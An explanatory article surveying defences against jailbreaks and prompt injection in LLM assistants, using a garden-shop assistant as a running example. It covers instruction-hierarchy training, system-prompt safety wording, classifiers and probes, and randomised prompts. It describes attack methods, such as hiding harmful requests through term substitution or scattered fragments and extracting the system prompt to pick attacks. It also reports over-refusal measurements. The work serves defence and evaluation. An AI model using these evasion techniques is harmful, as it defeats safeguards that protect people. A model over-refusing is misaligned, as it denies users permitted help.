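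In a harder test, 127 paid workers revised their attacks as they went and shared a cash bounty for each success. They got the original model to break its rules in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%. When a second copy of the trained model checked the replies, the rate was 7.1%. The check reduced the number of successful attacks from 31 tasks to 19, but a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time if the check had no effect. The rules were harmless, so the test measured whether the model obeyed its system prompt, not whether it refused dangerous requests. Guo and colleagues also trained an automated attacker against the finished model, and it succeeded increasingly often as its training continued.

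The training lowered the share of chat responses that judges preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%. To prevent unnecessary refusals, the researchers had to include harmless requests that looked forbidden in the training. Without them, the helpfulness score on the safety tests was 0.613 instead of 0.773.

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that existing training sets contain conflicts over the form of an answer but none between two whole tasks. They built 9,544 examples in which the system message and the user's message each ask the model to process the text of the other. For instance, the system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap the letter case of the system message. The correct response treats the user's message as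 text to process, even though it looks like an instruction.

They trained two open models with DPO on these examples and measured

conflict resistance = (score with a conflict) / (score without one),

so a model that scores 60% with a conflict and 80% without has a resistance of 75%. Average resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, on realistic tasks unlike the training examples. Average performance without conflicts changed by less than two points. In a few cases, resistance exceeded 100%, meaning that the model did better when there was a conflict, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of excessive caution. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

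Some applications need more priority levels for instructions than system, user and tool. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on prompts with many levels, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% right. GPT-5.4 got 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to work out, before they answer, which instructions conflict and which has priority.

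### Safety wording in the system prompt

The shop's developer cannot retrain the model but can add a safety rule to the system prompt. The rule could help the assistant tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just make it refuse more of both. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separated these effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

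Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and FA (for "false alarm") the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity and bias are then

- d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

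Suppose the shop's assistant refuses 75% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Then d′ is 0.674 + 1.645 = 2.32 and c is 0.49. If the developer adds a stern warning and the rates rise to 85% and 10%, c falls to 0.12 but d′ stays at 2.32. The assistant refuses more harmful requests only because it refuses more requests of both kinds. If the warning had raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 85% and left the rate for harmless ones at 5%, d′ would have risen to 2.68, meaning the assistant had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

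Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with system prompts that each emphasised one of eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests. The models' average c was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering, and every model had a lower c with the refusal prompts. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent.

Each kind of prompt also came in three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one gave conditions for applying it, and the clearest also gave a default for uncertain cases. The last two columns below show the refusal rates a model with these average values would have.

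| Wording | d′ | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with a default | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

Clearer wording lowered c at each step, while d′ did not change significantly. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were harmful, moving from the vague prompt to the clearest would stop about five more of them and turn away about 1,250 more harmless ones. In practice, fewer harmless requests would probably be turned away, because the test used harmless requests that looked dangerous.

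The results are less certain for leading models. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28–30 different requests. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on 68.6% of a sample of 105.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's method suggests when safety wording could counter distractors, although they did not add distractors to their requests. If distractors only make a model less willing to refuse, a firmer system prompt could compensate. If they make harmful requests harder to tell apart from harmless ones, a firmer prompt could restore refusals of harmful requests only by causing more refusals of harmless ones.

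The position of the wording also matters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested rules placed either before the user's message, as usual, or after it. The rules concerned form and wording, not safety. One attack filled the prompt with examples of answers that broke the rule. Gemma-3-12B resisted this attack much better when the rule came after the message, but it then tended to reveal the system prompt in its replies.

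Placing the rule after the message protected less well against a direct request to ignore the system prompt than placing it before. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gemma-3-12B scored 0.171 with the rule after the message and 0.427 with the rule before it. Steering the activations instead scored 0.870. A developer who moves the rules to the end may therefore improve protection against one attack but weaken it against another and disclose the default context.

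Repeating the rules at the end may also be less useful on newer models. When Guo and colleagues did this with the original GPT-5-Mini, the model followed the hierarchy more reliably but lost a little general ability. After hierarchy training, similar additions brought smaller gains and a larger loss of general ability, and some made the model less reliable.

### Checks outside the model

A classifier is a separate program that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks the text if that estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the reply.

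Harmless tasks can lower the score that an input classifier gives to a message, as in Tian and Tandon's formula. An output classifier depends less on the surrounding instructions. If the assistant explains how to vandalise the sign, the explanation is in the reply, whichever instructions led to it. The classifier also doesn't have to translate sentences or keep answers short, so blocking a reply doesn't conflict with another task. Harmless material in the reply could still dilute the score if the classifier averaged over the whole text, so it helps to check the reply in parts.

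This approach can miss replies that look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks of this kind on Anthropic's earlier system, which checked inputs and outputs separately. Some attackers had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the reply made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Others scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and asked the model to reassemble the request. Hiding a request can also make the answers less useful. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2%, one to 49% and the other to 32.3%.

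Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. To compare systems, paid testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

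| System | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap exchange classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The exchange classifier's rate was half that of the earlier system, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally secure, the chance of finding so few would still be about 25%. A stronger reason to expect an improvement is that a classifier that has the prompt can interpret replies that an output classifier cannot.

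The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier system. In the two-stage version, a lighter classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one, reducing compute by a factor of 5.4. Expert testers outside the bounty programme still found jailbreaks that worked across the questions, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system saves more by using activations that the protected model has already computed. For each token t, a linear probe estimates

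p(harmful) = σ(w · hₜ + b),

where hₜ is a list of activations, w and b are learned values, and σ turns the result into a probability. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the value inside σ over several consecutive tokens, so that one unusual token would not count as harm. The probe screens all traffic, and a combination of the probe and a separate classifier checks whatever it flags.

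This system used less than a fortieth of the compute that the single exchange classifier needed. In a trial where it only recorded what it would have blocked, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product.

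The probe may be more exposed to distraction than an external classifier, because it relies on activations that added instructions can change. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models still represented a request as harmful under some jailbreaks that weakened the refusal signal, so a probe for harm could still work when refusal fails. Combining the probe with an external classifier also reduces the risk from either one failing.

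A visitor who reads the shop's system prompt learns nothing about a filter like this. But Anthropic trained these classifiers to detect information about weapons capable of mass harm, so they would not block advice about a road sign. To also cover vandalism, fraud and harassment, a company would need classifiers trained on those subjects, where harmful answers are often harder to distinguish from acceptable ones.

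### Changing the system prompt between sessions

If knowing the default context helps an attacker, a developer can try to make that knowledge useless by changing the context. In the earlier example with two possible system prompts, attack A succeeded 60% of the time under the first prompt and 10% under the second, while attack B succeeded 10% of the time under the first and 50% under the second. If the shop always uses the same prompt, an attacker who knows it can choose the better attack and succeed 60% of the time under the first prompt or 50% under the second.

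Now suppose the shop picks a prompt at random for each session, using the first with probability q. The attacker knows both prompts and the value of q, but not which prompt is in use. The two attacks succeed with probability

- A: 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.5q
- B: 0.1q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.4q.

The shop does best when both attacks are equally likely to succeed, which happens when q is 4/9. Either attack then succeeds about 32% of the time, so random choice reduces the informed attacker's success rate from at least 50% to about 32%. But if the attacker can extract the prompt at the start of a session and attack later in it, the attacker regains the advantage. To prevent this, the shop would have to change the prompt with every message.

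*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a method in which a program randomly picks a system prompt template for each request, along with a pair of separators that mark where the user's text begins and ends. An attacker who doesn't know the separators finds it harder to write text that appears to come from outside them. The method adds about 0.06 milliseconds per request, according to *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026).

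According to the 2026 paper, a weakness of the original software is that it is public, so an attacker can read the full list of separators and prepare for them. The improved version generates new separators for each request from a random value that the attacker doesn't have. Knowing how the program works should then give no advantage, and a separator leaked in one reply is useless against the next request.

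These methods address prompt injection. A distractor jailbreak doesn't need to disguise where its text comes from, so random separators would probably do little to stop one. Changing the rules themselves might do more, but the shop still needs the assistant to answer briefly and use the stock search, however the rules are worded. The jailbreaks built from GPT-4V's system prompt still worked after the researchers paraphrased it, which suggests rewording alone may not be enough.

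Rewording the prompt can also make a model less safe, as Park and colleagues found with Llama-2-13B. In most of the models they tested, the same attack worked best under every prompt, so hiding which prompt was in use would not have changed the attacker's choice. A developer should therefore test each version of the prompt before using it and reject the weak ones.

Anyone testing a defence in the prompt should also specify what the attacker knows. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites the user's prompt, distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, those who know that one exists and those who know its exact rule. Its experiments cover only the first group, and it claims no protection against the last.

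### Testing refusal as people will use the model

A test of bare requests would have missed the problem in OLMo 2, but even a small test with constraints would probably have found it. If 7.63% of responses are harmful, the average rate, the chance of seeing no harmful response to 40 different constrained requests, with one response each, is about 0.9237⁴⁰, or 4%.

The garden shop's developer could send each harmful request in several forms: alone, with a word limit, with a required format and alongside a few harmless tasks. Each form should get the same number of attempts. Sending harmless requests in the same forms would show whether the assistant refuses too much, and would let the developer calculate d′ and c for each form. If d′ stays the same when tasks are added but c rises, the tasks have made the assistant less willing to refuse. If d′ falls, its refusals distinguish harmful requests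 from harmless ones less accurately.

All of these tests should use the complete default context, including the tool descriptions and any external filters. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) is a large-scale example. It treats one small model, Gemma-3-4B, under 100 different system prompts as 100 separate systems and runs 2,622 attack prompts on each, about 262,000 calls in total. A shop with one assistant needs to test only its own system prompt, but should repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

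The choice of model also matters, because current frontier models range from almost immune to easily broken when an attacker combines known techniques.

Finally, some testers should have the system prompt and permission to adapt their attacks to it. They should count their attempts on a copy of the assistant separately from those on the live one.
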